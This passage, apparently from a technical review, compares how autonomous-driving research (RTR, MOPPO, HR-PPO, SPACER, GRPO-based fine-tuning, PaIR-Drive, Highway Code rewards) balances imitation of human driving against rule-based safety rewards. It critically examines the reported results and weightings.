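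The best imitation weight is hard to reuse because other training settings also affect the balance. Lu and colleagues run eight reinforcement learning updates for each imitation update and use half the learning rate for the imitation updates. These settings give imitation a sixteenth of the influence it would have under equal treatment, before counting λ or the size of either gradient. They found the settings by grid search and list the need to choose the balance by trial as a limitation.

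### RTR: a constraint that became a penalty (2023)

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, worked on simulated traffic at the self-driving company Waabi. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained a car to overtake.) Their method, Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), starts from a constraint:

minimise KL(P_π ‖ P_human) subject to E_π[R(τ)] ≥ 0

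Here τ is a whole drive, P_π and P_human are the probabilities of that drive under the policy and under human driving, and R is −1 for a collision or road departure and 0 otherwise. Since R is never positive, the constraint allows no violations.

The standard way to handle a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier λ:

KL(P_π ‖ P_human) − λ E_π[R(τ)]

The KL divergence contains the negative of the policy's entropy H, so the objective becomes

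E_π[−log P_human(τ) − λ R(τ)] − H(π)

Nobody knows P_human, so Zhang and colleagues assume that a drive becomes exponentially less likely as its distance D from the recorded drive grows. Then −log P_human(τ) equals D plus a constant. They also drop the entropy, which made no useful difference in their tests. What remains is

E_π[D(τ, τ_human)] − λ E_π[R(τ)]

A true constrained method would raise λ for as long as the policy kept breaking the rules. Zhang and colleagues keep it constant and acknowledge in an appendix that this makes RTR a penalty method. Like RAIL, RTR starts from a ban on breaking the rules but is trained with a finite penalty for doing so.

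RTR differs from BC-SAC mainly in its imitation signal. RTR lets the policy drive every car from a recorded starting point, then compares the resulting paths with the recorded ones. The policy therefore gets an imitation signal in states it reached through its own errors. The equations of vehicle motion are differentiable, so training can calculate how each action should change to bring the path closer to the recorded one. The rule term is a yes-or-no event, so it needs reinforcement learning. Each update adds the imitation and rule gradients.

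### Generated scenarios

Waabi's safety engineers designed families of dangerous scenarios to give the policy practice in near-accidents. In each scenario, one scripted car cuts in, brakes hard or merges. A program varied the positions, speeds, timing and aggressiveness to produce 333 scenarios from 25 families, and Zhang and colleagues used about half for training. No human drove these scenes, so the policy can learn from them only through the rule reward. The ordinary data were 465 highway recordings for training and 115 for testing, each 20 seconds long.

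The displacement errors below are distances from the recorded position after five seconds. Collision and road-departure figures are percentages of simulated vehicles.

| Method | Collisions, ordinary | Off road, ordinary | Displacement error | Collisions, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 22.1 | 58.7 | 4.50 m | 17.0 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.98 m | 12.1 |
| Reward alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 56.92 m | 4.3 |
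| Cloning plus reward | 3.1 | 1.9 | 47.30 m | 4.5 |
| RTR | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.16 m | 3.6 |

The policy trained on reward alone avoided accidents by braking. Almost all of its 57 m error lay along the direction of travel, equivalent to driving about 11 m/s too slowly on average. RTR was about as safe and stayed almost as close to the human paths as closed-loop imitation did. Behavior cloning had the lowest displacement error but drove most of its cars off the road, so displacement error is a poor guide by itself.

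Zhang and colleagues' combination of behaviour cloning and reward, modelled on BC-SAC, also drove far too slowly. They attribute this to the lack of an imitation signal outside the recorded states. Waymo's own BC-SAC policy trained on millions of recordings and, with either of the two larger datasets, covered at least 88% of the distance human drivers did, so Zhang and colleagues' result does not show that BC-SAC itself drives too slowly.

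The cost of RTR's rule term in realism is uncertain because the published tables disagree. Closed-loop imitation has a displacement error of 4.98 m in the main results and 4.50 m in the weight sweep, where the same figure belongs to cloning in the main results. RTR's increase was therefore either 0.18 m or 0.66 m. RTR matched the human distribution of accelerations almost as well as imitation did, but its divergence from human speeds rose from 0.23 to 0.33. (A second table gives the 0.33 for position in the lane instead.)

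A separate test supports RTR's realism. Zhang and colleagues generated traffic with each method, trained a network on each set to predict vehicle movements, and tested the networks on real recordings. The prediction error was 1.58 m with RTR's traffic, 1.75 m with traffic from closed-loop imitation and 15.42 m with traffic from reward alone.

### Where RTR's improvement came from

When RTR trained on the ordinary recordings alone, 9.6% of its vehicles crashed in the generated scenarios, compared with 12.1% for pure imitation. Adding the generated scenarios to training lowered this to 3.6%. About 70% of the total improvement over pure imitation came from adding these scenarios, though imitation alone could not have used them because they have no demonstrations. Adding recordings selected for difficulty, instead of the generated scenarios, lowered RTR's crash rate only to 9.0%.

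The test scenarios came from the same 25 families as the training ones. In a harder test with 11 new families, RTR had a collision rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.8% for imitation, so it had learned more than how to handle particular scripts.

The weight mattered surprisingly little. With half of training on generated scenarios, the results were:

| Weight λ | Collisions, ordinary | Displacement error | Collisions, generated |
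|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 5.50 m | 3.61% |
| 5 | 0.38% | 5.16 m | 3.61% |
| 10 | 0.52% | 5.10 m | 3.82% |

A tenfold increase in the weight made no clear difference to safety, and the displacement error fell slightly. One plausible reason is that a policy that rarely breaks a rule is rarely penalized, however large the penalty is. Raising the share of generated scenarios from 50% to 70% at λ = 5 had a clearer effect. The displacement error increased from 5.16 m to 6.10 m, while collisions in the generated scenarios barely changed.

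### MOPPO: separate gradients (2022)

Optimising a weighted sum can improve one objective by making the other worse. In *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this with multi-objective proximal policy optimisation (MOPPO). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

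The imitation reward comes from a GAIL critic. The hand-written reward subtracts 2 for a collision and adds up to 0.1 per step for speed. At ten steps per second, two seconds at maximum speed offset the collision penalty. MOPPO collects separate drives for the two rewards and calculates a gradient from each set. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network would raise that reward fastest.

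If the gradients point in conflicting directions, meaning that the angle between them exceeds 90°, MOPPO removes the conflicting part of each. For an imitation gradient g and a rule gradient h, the corrected imitation gradient is

g′ = g − (g · h / |h|²) h

and the corrected rule gradient h′ follows the same formula with g and h exchanged. The update is g′ + h′.

Suppose the imitation gradient is g = (1, 0) and the rule gradient is h = (−2, 1). Their plain sum is (−1, 1), which moves against imitation. Their dot product is −2, so the corrected gradients are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and the update is (0.2, 1.4). This update has a positive dot product with both original gradients, so a small enough step improves both rewards.

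The designer still has to choose a balance when using the projection. Doubling h doubles h′ but leaves g′ unchanged, so the scale of the rewards still matters. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both corrected gradients are zero and there is no update. A weighted sum of the original gradients could still produce one, in the direction of whichever gradient is larger after weighting.

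### Does projection beat addition?

Koeberle and colleagues used recordings from a German roundabout. The policy controlled only how far the car moved along a path that a routing program had chosen, so it could not leave the road. They trained on 1,200 scenarios and tested on 128 others, each 15 seconds long. The table shows log replay results for policies that also trained against replayed cars. Displacement error is the average distance from the human path.

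| Method | Error over 5 s | Error over 15 s | Collisions | Front collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 2.94 m | 4.66 m | 40% | 30% |
| Reward alone | 3.74 m | 8.13 m | 17% | 10% |
| Plain sum | 2.17 m | 6.11 m | 32% | 10% |
| MOPPO | 2.45 m | 4.60 m | 28% | 20% |

GAIL stayed much closer to the human paths than the policy trained on rule rewards alone, but that policy crashed less than half as often. MOPPO matched GAIL's error over 15 seconds with fewer collisions, and Koeberle and colleagues concluded that it balances imitation and rule rewards better than adding the two rewards together.

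The safety evidence for that conclusion is weak. In 128 scenarios, the difference between 32% and 28% is about five crashes. Two equally safe policies would typically differ by about six percentage points by chance alone.

The comparison reverses for front collisions, in which the other vehicle is within a 60° cone ahead. Koeberle and colleagues regard these as the better measure of the policy's responsibility, because some rear collisions are unavoidable in log replay. The plain sum had half as many front collisions as MOPPO, a difference of about 13 crashes, which is harder to attribute to chance. A second table gives MOPPO's rate as 22%, which would widen the gap. Most of the plain sum's collisions were from the side or behind. Together with its larger error over 15 seconds, this could mean that its policy drove more slowly than the recorded drivers.

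Koeberle and colleagues also tested only one plain sum, with a weight of 0.5 on each reward. A sum with different weights might have matched MOPPO's displacement error with fewer crashes. To show that projection is better, they would have had to compare MOPPO with sums using a range of weights.

The most striking result came from another version of MOPPO, which had collisions in only 10% of scenarios and an error of 4.65 m over 15 seconds. This version trained on each scenario twice, once with replayed cars and once with reactive cars controlled by a rule-based driver. No version of GAIL or the plain sum was trained this way, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of projection from that of the extra traffic.

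### Learning against replayed cars

Koeberle and colleagues then repeated the test with the reactive cars in place of the replayed ones.

| Method | Traffic in training | Collisions, log replay | Collisions, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Replayed | 40% | 78% |
| Plain sum | Replayed | 32% | 77% |
| MOPPO | Replayed | 28% | 66% |
| MOPPO | Both | 10% | 32% |
| Reward alone | Replayed | 17% | 40% |
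| Reward alone | Reactive | 44% | 28% |
| Reward alone | Both | 17% | 21% |

In a replayed roundabout, traffic leaves a gap exactly where the recorded driver went through. A policy that copies the driver's timing can use that gap without learning to judge whether other cars will yield. When those cars behave differently, the gap may close. The plain sum's collision penalty helped little because the policy had practised avoiding only cars on fixed paths. The policy trained only with reactive cars had the opposite problem and crashed more often among replayed ones.

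Most of the collisions in GAIL's 78% figure came from the side or behind. These rose from 10% to 51%, while front collisions changed little, from 30% to 27%. Some of the increase may come from flaws in the test traffic, because the rule-based cars monitored only a 60° cone ahead of them, and a car driven by the same rules still crashed in 20% of the reactive scenarios. The plain sum gives clearer evidence of a learned weakness, because its front collisions rose from 10% to 25%.

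### Human-regularised self-play (2024)

Self-play avoids both fixed recordings and hand-written traffic by letting copies of one policy drive all the cars. The copies can develop habits that suit each other but not people, such as passing much too close. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a small imitation signal to prevent this. Their method, human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), minimises

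(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × KL(clone ‖ policy)

The clone is a fixed policy, trained beforehand by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of driving. Apart from a constant, this KL term has the same form as BC-SAC's cloning term, so it is also better at preserving human habits than at discouraging new ones. But the clone gives action probabilities in every state the policy reaches, including states that are not in the recordings.

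A car earns a reward of 1 for arriving within 2 m of its destination. One that crashes or leaves the road is removed and can no longer earn the reward, but it receives no explicit penalty. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2, and 0.06 gave the best policy overall. The table shows percentages of vehicles in the 200 training scenes.

| Test | Policy | Reached goal | Off road | Collided |
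|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | PPO | 93.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Self-play | HR-PPO | 93.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Log replay | PPO | 72.8 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Log replay | HR-PPO | 83.8 | 5.6 | 10.1 |

Plain PPO did about as well as HR-PPO when driving among copies of itself, but it crashed more than twice as often among recorded human drivers. HR-PPO also stayed closer to the human paths, with a displacement score of 0.54 against 1.32 for plain PPO. These scores are not average distances in metres, since a constant error of 5 m over 80 steps would score only 0.56 under the published formula.

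In the main comparison, which used one training run per method, HR-PPO did slightly better than PPO in self-play. Over ten runs on 50 scenes, it did worse, averaging 5.0% collisions and 5.1% road departures, compared with 3.3% and 3.5% for PPO. Human data therefore seems to make driving somewhat less safe among identical cars but improve coordination with human-driven ones. The ten-run comparison does not include log replay, so the size of the improvement in coordination is known only from single runs.

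The clone also passes on errors in its training data. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer each driver's steering and acceleration from recorded positions, then round the values to a grid. Replaying these actions took randomly chosen cars off the road 12% of the time. HR-PPO avoided most of these mistakes, but it left the road more often as the weight on the clone rose.

As in the roundabout study, policies adapted to the traffic they trained in. In 10,000 new scenes, a version of HR-PPO trained alone among replayed cars collided less often than the self-play version in log replay (11.4% against 14.7%), but more often when the policies drove every car (10.3% against 6.4%).

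### Larger reference models and longer training (2025–2026)

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the small clone with a large traffic model trained on human driving. The policy can receive a reward for choosing actions to which the model assigns high probability, and a KL penalty when its action probabilities differ from the model's. This penalty is an average over the policy's own actions, unlike the one in HR-PPO.

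The parts were tested separately with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores realism from 0 to 1. The displacement error is for whichever of several simulated drives came closest to the recorded one.

| Training signal | Realism | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.43 m |
| Goal reward and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.05 m |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.08 m |
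| KL penalty and rule penalties | 0.74 | 4.73 m |

Rewarding likely actions did not help by itself. It encourages the policy to pick the most common action every time, while the KL penalty pushes it to reproduce the whole range of actions. The last row uses only penalties for collisions and leaving the road, with no reward for reaching a goal, so it is the simplest form of reward augmentation. In their main comparison, Chang and colleagues also report that their policy had fewer collisions and road departures than the large imitation models they tested. The best of those models still had higher realism, at 0.766 against 0.741.

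These results conflict with a test in the RTR study. Zhang and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep their policy close to a fixed imitation policy, and its displacement error rose from 5 m to between 15 and 26 m. They concluded that errors in the fixed policy did more harm than comparing paths directly. The studies differ in their reference models, roads and amounts of training, so their results do not show which imitation signal is generally better.

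In Chang and colleagues' comparison, HR-PPO improved realism only from 0.710 to 0.716. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) got much more from a similar method by training for 20 billion steps, up from 140 million in 2024. Their reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and the KL term has a fixed weight of 0.075. They tested on 10,000 new scenes in log replay.

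| Measure | Reward alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the policy | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Road departures | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached goal with neither | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Displacement error | 14.07 m | 5.93 m |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The human data made the driving much more human-like without changing the overall success rate. It mainly replaced collisions with road departures. The remaining collisions were also milder, as the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

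Most of the improvement in displacement error came from slower driving. The agent trained on reward alone finished its drives in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the agent also trained on human data. The reward has no speed term, but with a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 0.68 of its full value after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Discounting therefore rewarded faster driving, and the imitation signal partly offset this.

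Training on thirty hours of demonstrations gave about the same realism score as training on thirty minutes, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone limits the score. A large imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored 0.755 but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also uses self-play to reduce the need for recordings, adapting policies to a new city using its maps but no local demonstrations.

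Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of human data and the number of training scenes but kept the KL weight fixed. Their results therefore do not show whether a smaller weight would have prevented the extra road departures, or how much it would have reduced realism.

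## Rule rewards added after imitation training

Many planners from 2025 and 2026 are trained in two stages rather than jointly. The planner first learns to copy recorded human paths. It is then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on a rule-based score, often the PDMS. The PDMS averages progress, time to collision and comfort, and multiplies that average by penalty factors for collisions and leaving the road.

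*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a driving model built on the vision-language model Qwen, gives the usual reasons for the second stage. A recording shows only one of several acceptable ways to drive through a scene, and the imitation loss penalises all the others. The loss also measures only distance from the human path, so a plan that is half a metre off gets the same loss whether it veers towards an empty lane or towards a cyclist.

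With a NAVSIM-style score, each plan is a single decision. The planner outputs a path of a few seconds and a simulator scores it, so there is no need to work out which of many earlier actions was responsible for the score. But every plan starts from a recorded moment, so the planner is still not trained in states that its own errors have led to. This kind of fine-tuning therefore does not directly address compounding error.

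The score can come from several sources. *STEER* (2026) uses the PDMS as its main reward and adds checks that the output has a valid format and that the model's written decision matches its path. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* uses the PDMS for NAVSIM scenes. For Waymo scenes, it uses a score based on how close a plan comes to paths that people have rated. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to predict the sub-scores from a camera image, because the PDMS needs annotated maps and vehicle positions. It also adds scores for obeying the route command and for legality, since a plan that safely misses its turn can still get a high PDMS. The learned model judged collisions and road departures correctly in about 81% of test cases.

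### One GRPO update

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first used to train language models in mathematics. It needs no network to estimate future reward, because it compares plans for the same scene with each other:

1. The planner samples several plans for one scene.
2. A simulator gives each plan a score.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the plan's advantage.
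4. An update makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four plans score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, and the last scores 0 because it leaves the road. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.354.

| Plan | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
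| D (off the road) | 0 | −0.6 | −1.70 |

The update mostly pushes the planner away from plan D. It also makes the mediocre plan C more likely, because D's low reward pulls the group's mean below C's reward. If the planner had sampled only A, B and C, the mean would have been 0.8 and the update would have made C less likely. The advantage measures how a plan compares with the others in its group, and is only a weak indication of whether the plan is good in itself.

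Most versions also limit the size of the step. With a common limit of 20%, if plan A had a probability of 10% when the planner sampled it, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 12%.

### Why the division can backfire

In a second, easier scene, the four plans score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The standard deviation is only 0.007, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01 therefore pushes the planner almost as hard as leaving the road did in the first scene.

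*NoRD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO's division by the spread of scores matters most when imitation training has produced a weak planner. The study trained a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and outputs a driving path, on only 80,000 NAVSIM samples. The model's plans for difficult manoeuvres had very mixed scores, so the division shrank the training signal from these scenes. GRPO mainly improved scenes that the planner already handled well.

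Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the mean but leaves out the division. The PDMS below is on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other columns are average sub-scores.

| Training | PDMS | No collision | On the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.7 | 96.5 | 86.4 | 71.6 |
| Then GRPO | 77.2 | 91.9 | 90.1 | 80.1 |
| Then Dr. GRPO | 85.6 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 79.3 |

GRPO improves overall performance slightly but worsens the collision score. The improvement with Dr. GRPO may not come entirely from dropping the division, because Rawal and colleagues report that this training also omitted the KL penalty and used different limits for raising and lowering a plan's probability.

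The planner Plan-R1 uses VD-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that preserves the absolute size of the rewards so that one objective, such as safety, can keep its priority over another, such as comfort.

### Holding the planner near human driving

A rule-based score is a poor measure of whether a plan looks human, so training on it can gradually undo what the model learned from imitation. To prevent this, designers use several methods to keep the model close to human driving, and often combine them.

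A KL penalty penalises the planner for moving its action probabilities away from those of a frozen earlier version. *Apollo World* (2026), which builds simulated driving environments, uses one with a weight of 0.3. It also keeps two imitation losses during fine-tuning, and its reward penalises departures from the recorded motion.

The frozen version only approximates human drivers, and the penalty also discourages changes that would correct its mistakes. The reference can also change during training. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, fine-tuned one part of their planner in two rounds and used the result of the first as the reference for the second. In PaIR-Drive, the planner that Lian and colleagues applied to human paths, the penalty is measured from the previous reinforcement learning policy. In both cases, as with RAIL's trust region, small permitted changes can add up to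 a large one.

GRPO weakens this anchor unevenly because it divides the scores by their standard deviation σ but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. This has the same effect on the balance between them as multiplying the penalty's weight by σ. In the two invented scenes, σ is 0.354 and 0.007, so the anchor is 50 times weaker in the easy scene, where the scores differ less and there is less reason to change the policy.

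**A reward for staying near the recorded path** is more direct. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) used an early version for simulated traffic. At each step, the reward subtracts the vehicle's distance in metres from the recorded position, and a fixed penalty if the vehicle is colliding. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* adds a displacement term to the PDMS or the rater-based score. Such a term partly brings back the problem the second stage was meant to solve, because it again favours the one path the human happened to take.

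Even a small weight on such a term can have a large effect under GRPO. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* samples eight plans per scene and divides their rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards. If all eight get the same PDMS, only the displacement term separates them, and the division scales its effect up to the same size whatever its weight. The term matters much less where the rules rank the plans clearly. Rules therefore have more influence in hard scenes, and imitation has more in easy ones. A designer may want this, but can't tell from the weight alone that it will happen.

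*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) uses the same group-based algorithm, but its only reward is closeness to the expert's path. A reinforcement learning stage therefore does not by itself mean that rules have been added.

In *SilentWAM*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) at the robotaxi company Zoox keep the pull towards the recorded path outside the group comparison. Their loss adds 0.1 times the distance between the plan and the recording, so the pull doesn't depend on how the scores in a group are spread. They also set the advantage to −1 for a plan that causes a collision, and to 0 instead of a negative value for any other plan that scores below the mean. Plan D from the first example would get 0 if it hit nothing, so the update would not push the planner away from it. They later train briefly with a separate loss for any corner of the car outside the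 drivable area, because the sampled plans give little signal about this.

**The choice of plans to sample** also keeps the planner close to what it learned by imitation, though less obviously, because GRPO can only reinforce plans that are sampled. *SilentWAM* creates them by stretching the current plan lengthwise and sideways, each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8%. If the current plan goes straight ahead, its sideways positions are close to zero and stay there when stretched, so the car can learn to go faster or slower but not to swerve. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* bends its plans smoothly by about 1.7 m lengthwise and 0.26 m sideways in each of the last three steps that generate a plan. This allows somewhat more variety, but a lane change is still unlikely to appear unless the planner already generates such plans.

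**A fixed vocabulary** limits which movements a planner can make. Rawal and colleagues cut the recorded paths into half-second pieces and reduced them to 2,048 typical ones. Their planner builds a four-second path from eight of these. They chose this design to keep the output short, and they use no KL penalty, but the vocabulary also limits how far the planner can drift from human driving, because every half-second of a plan must resemble something a person did.

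The vocabulary constrains the planner only loosely, though. Eight pieces can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁶ ways, and the planner can still use ordinary human braking where no human would brake, or run a red light using normal pieces of driving. The vocabulary therefore rules out odd manoeuvres, such as InfoGAIL's weaving, much better than it rules out odd decisions. It also has to be large enough. With only 512 pieces, the PDMS fell from 85.6 to 83.1, perhaps because the smaller set could not represent sharp turns.

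### PaIR-Drive's parallel branches

Lian and colleagues argue that sequential fine-tuning is the wrong design, whichever anchor it uses, because the planner can drift until it is worse than it was before fine-tuning, and its final quality depends on where it started. They argue that alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning doesn't solve this because two conflicting objectives still change the same network.

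PaIR-Drive trains two branches separately. The imitation branch learns to copy the human path. The second branch receives the human path and learns to change it. At each step it proposes offsets for different intentions, such as left, right, faster or slower, so the proposals spread out like a tree. A simulator scores 15 of the resulting paths, and GRPO uses the scores to update the second branch.

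On the road, the starting point is the imitation branch's plan, since there is no human path to use. A learned scoring model then picks the final plan from the tree. Because the second branch was trained on human paths, it can be attached to a different imitation planner without retraining. But it was trained to correct human driving, and the planner errors it must correct on the road may look quite different.

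TransFuser's PDMS rose from 84.0 to 87.9 with sequential GRPO and to 89.7 with the parallel design. Its comfort score stayed at 100 with sequential GRPO but fell to 93.1 with the parallel design.

The difference is hard to credit to the parallel training because the method also uses a learned scorer, and choosing among several plans helps any planner. Lian and colleagues checked this by adding only the scorer to another planner, DiffusionDrive, which raised its PDMS from 88.1 to 90.2. They report 94.0 for the full method, but that matches their best-of-six result, which counts only the best of six plans. The full method's ordinary score is 91.2, one point above the scorer alone. If 90.2 is also an ordinary score, the scorer accounts for about two thirds of the gain from 88.1 to 91.2.

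### Fine-tuning on the Highway Code

The PDMS covers few traffic laws. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, wrote three checks based on the UK Highway Code:

- **Speed (Rule 125):** the car must stay below the lowest of four limits, set by the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
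- **Following distance (Rule 126):** the gap must be at least a base stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of the factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle.
- **Priority (Rule H):** the car must start to slow down when, for example, a pedestrian is waiting to cross the road it is turning into.

The policy takes a camera image, the car's state and a route instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. A separate vision-language model lists facts about the scene from the image, such as a wet road or a pedestrian at a crossing. A logic program determines which rules are active, and a simple model of vehicle motion predicts where each candidate action would take the car.

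The first stage trained on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. The demonstrations came from a scripted driver, not from people. In the second stage, the policy sampled four actions per image and received this reward for each:

R = (average over active rules of +1 if satisfied, −1 if violated) + 0.05 × (share satisfied) − ‖a − a*‖²

Here a is the sampled action and a* is the demonstrator's action. If the policy satisfies a share f of the active rules, the average is 2f − 1, so the first two terms add up to 2.05f − 1. The bonus only makes the rule part count 2.5% more against the imitation penalty.

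The average has a larger effect. The penalty for failing to yield is 2.05 points when the priority rule is the only one active and 0.68 when all three rules are active. The penalty for failing to yield to a pedestrian is therefore a third as large when there is also a speed limit and a vehicle ahead, and it is the same as the penalty for driving slightly too fast.

### Normalising the two signals separately

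Dagda and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO with group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO). GRPO adds the rule reward and the imitation penalty, then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each within the group before combining them, so that a difference in scale doesn't decide which signal dominates.

Suppose one rule is active and two of the four sampled actions satisfy it. Of the two that satisfy it, one is slightly closer to the demonstrator's action, and the same is true of the two that don't.

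| Action | Rule reward | Imitation penalty | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys, closer | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Obeys, further away | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Violates, closer | −1 | 0.01 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Violates, further away | −1 | 0.05 | −1.02 | −2 |

With GRPO, the outcome depends almost entirely on the rule. With GDPO, a difference of 0.04 in the imitation penalty counts as much as breaking the rule, and an action that breaks the rule can score the same as one that obeys it. GDPO's separate normalisation replaces the designer's weights with equal ones, which is a strong choice when one signal is a safety rule and the other is a small difference in throttle. It also cancels the 0.05 bonus completely.

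The test used about 3,600 new images. The rule scores run from −1, when the policy always violates an active rule, to +1, when it never does.

| Measure | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks passed | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
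| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Average steering error | 18.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% |

All three methods both improved rule compliance and came closer to the demonstrator. Their pass rates differ by less than the variation between training runs, which is about 0.5 points. Dr. GRPO did slightly better without the KL penalty that the other two used, which suggests that the imitation penalty was enough to keep the policy from drifting here.

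It is less surprising that there was no trade-off given how weak the first stage was. Throttle runs from 0 to 1, so a policy that always chose half throttle could never be wrong by more than 50%, and the imitation-only policy was wrong by 47% on average. The second stage compares every sampled action with the demonstrator's, so it also added 15 more rounds of imitation training, which may explain some of the better rule compliance.

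### Removing one rule at a time

To find out what each rule contributed, Dagda and colleagues retrained the Dr. GRPO policy without it. The table shows the percentage of violations.

| Rules in the reward | Priority | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Without priority | 6.1 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Without speed | 5.4 | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| Without following distance | 4.4 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

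The paper concludes that each rule mainly improves the behaviour it describes. The results support this for following distance, but not for speed or priority. Removing the speed rule hardly affected speeding, yet it raised priority violations almost as much as removing the priority rule did. This may be because a car can satisfy all three rules by slowing down, so training with one rule partly improves compliance with the others.

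The priority figures are also hard to compare with the imitation-only policy, which failed to yield every time it should have. A following-distance score of 0.80 means the rule is violated in about 10% of the cases where it applies, but the table above gives 5.9%. The percentages therefore seem to be shares of a larger set of images. If so, the 6.1% for priority could include most of the scenes where the car had to yield.

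The experiment included no run without the imitation penalty and none without the bonus. Training with the imitation penalty alone would have been the most useful comparison, because it would show how much the policy improved just by copying the demonstrator better. The clearest evidence that the rules helped comes from icy roads, where compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues attribute the low starting figure to demonstrations that broke the rule, which better copying would not fix.

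The same checking program supplied the training reward and the test result, so an error in how it processes an image would affect both. In the test, the policy only predicted actions for recorded images and never drove the car. The priority check passes as soon as the car begins to slow, even if it would not stop in time.

### Separating a new reward from more training

Papers usually measure gains by comparing a planner before and after the second stage. These are PDMS results on NAVSIM, where recorded human drivers score about 95.

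| Planner | After imitation | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoRD, Dr. GRPO | 76.7 | 85.6 | 9.0 |
| InternVL3-2B, learned reward | 80.8 | 82.2 | 1.4 |
| TransFuser, GRPO | 84.0 | 87.9 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3-8B, learned reward | 85.6 | 86.8 | 1.2 |
| ReCogDrive, GRPO | 86.8 | 89.6 | 2.8 |
| DiffusionDriveV2, learned reward | 89.1 | 90.7 | 1.6 |
| SilentWAM, PDMS and road-edge loss | 91.1 | 92.0 | 0.9 |

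The learned-reward results come from Chen and colleagues, and those for TransFuser and ReCogDrive come from Lian and colleagues. Among the planners trained directly on the PDMS, those with higher starting scores gained less. None of these before-and-after figures can separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the additional training.

Ma and colleagues ran a better-controlled test for one added term. Their planner first produces a path by imitation, and two small networks then correct its positions and headings. After fine-tuning the position network on the PDMS, they added a progress bonus:

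λ × EP × (2 − EP), if the plan has full marks for collisions, road, time to collision and comfort, otherwise 0

EP is the progress sub-score. The condition stops the planner from earning the bonus by driving dangerously. The formula rewards gains most when EP is low, adding 0.75 for the first half of the progress score and 0.25 for the second half.

All versions started from the same saved network and trained for five more passes through the data. Only λ differed between them. The version with λ = 0 continued training with the original reward.

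| Weight λ | PDMS | Difference from λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.738 | – |
| 0.5 | 88.749 | +0.010 |
| 1 | 88.840 | +0.101 |
| 2 | 88.720 | −0.018 |

The best weight added 0.1 points, compared with 1.1 points for introducing and training the position network as a whole. Ma and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. For other pairs of their systems on the same test, the 95% intervals extended about 0.2 to 0.4 points either side of the difference, so a gain of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. That gain is also the best result from three weights, measured on the test set.

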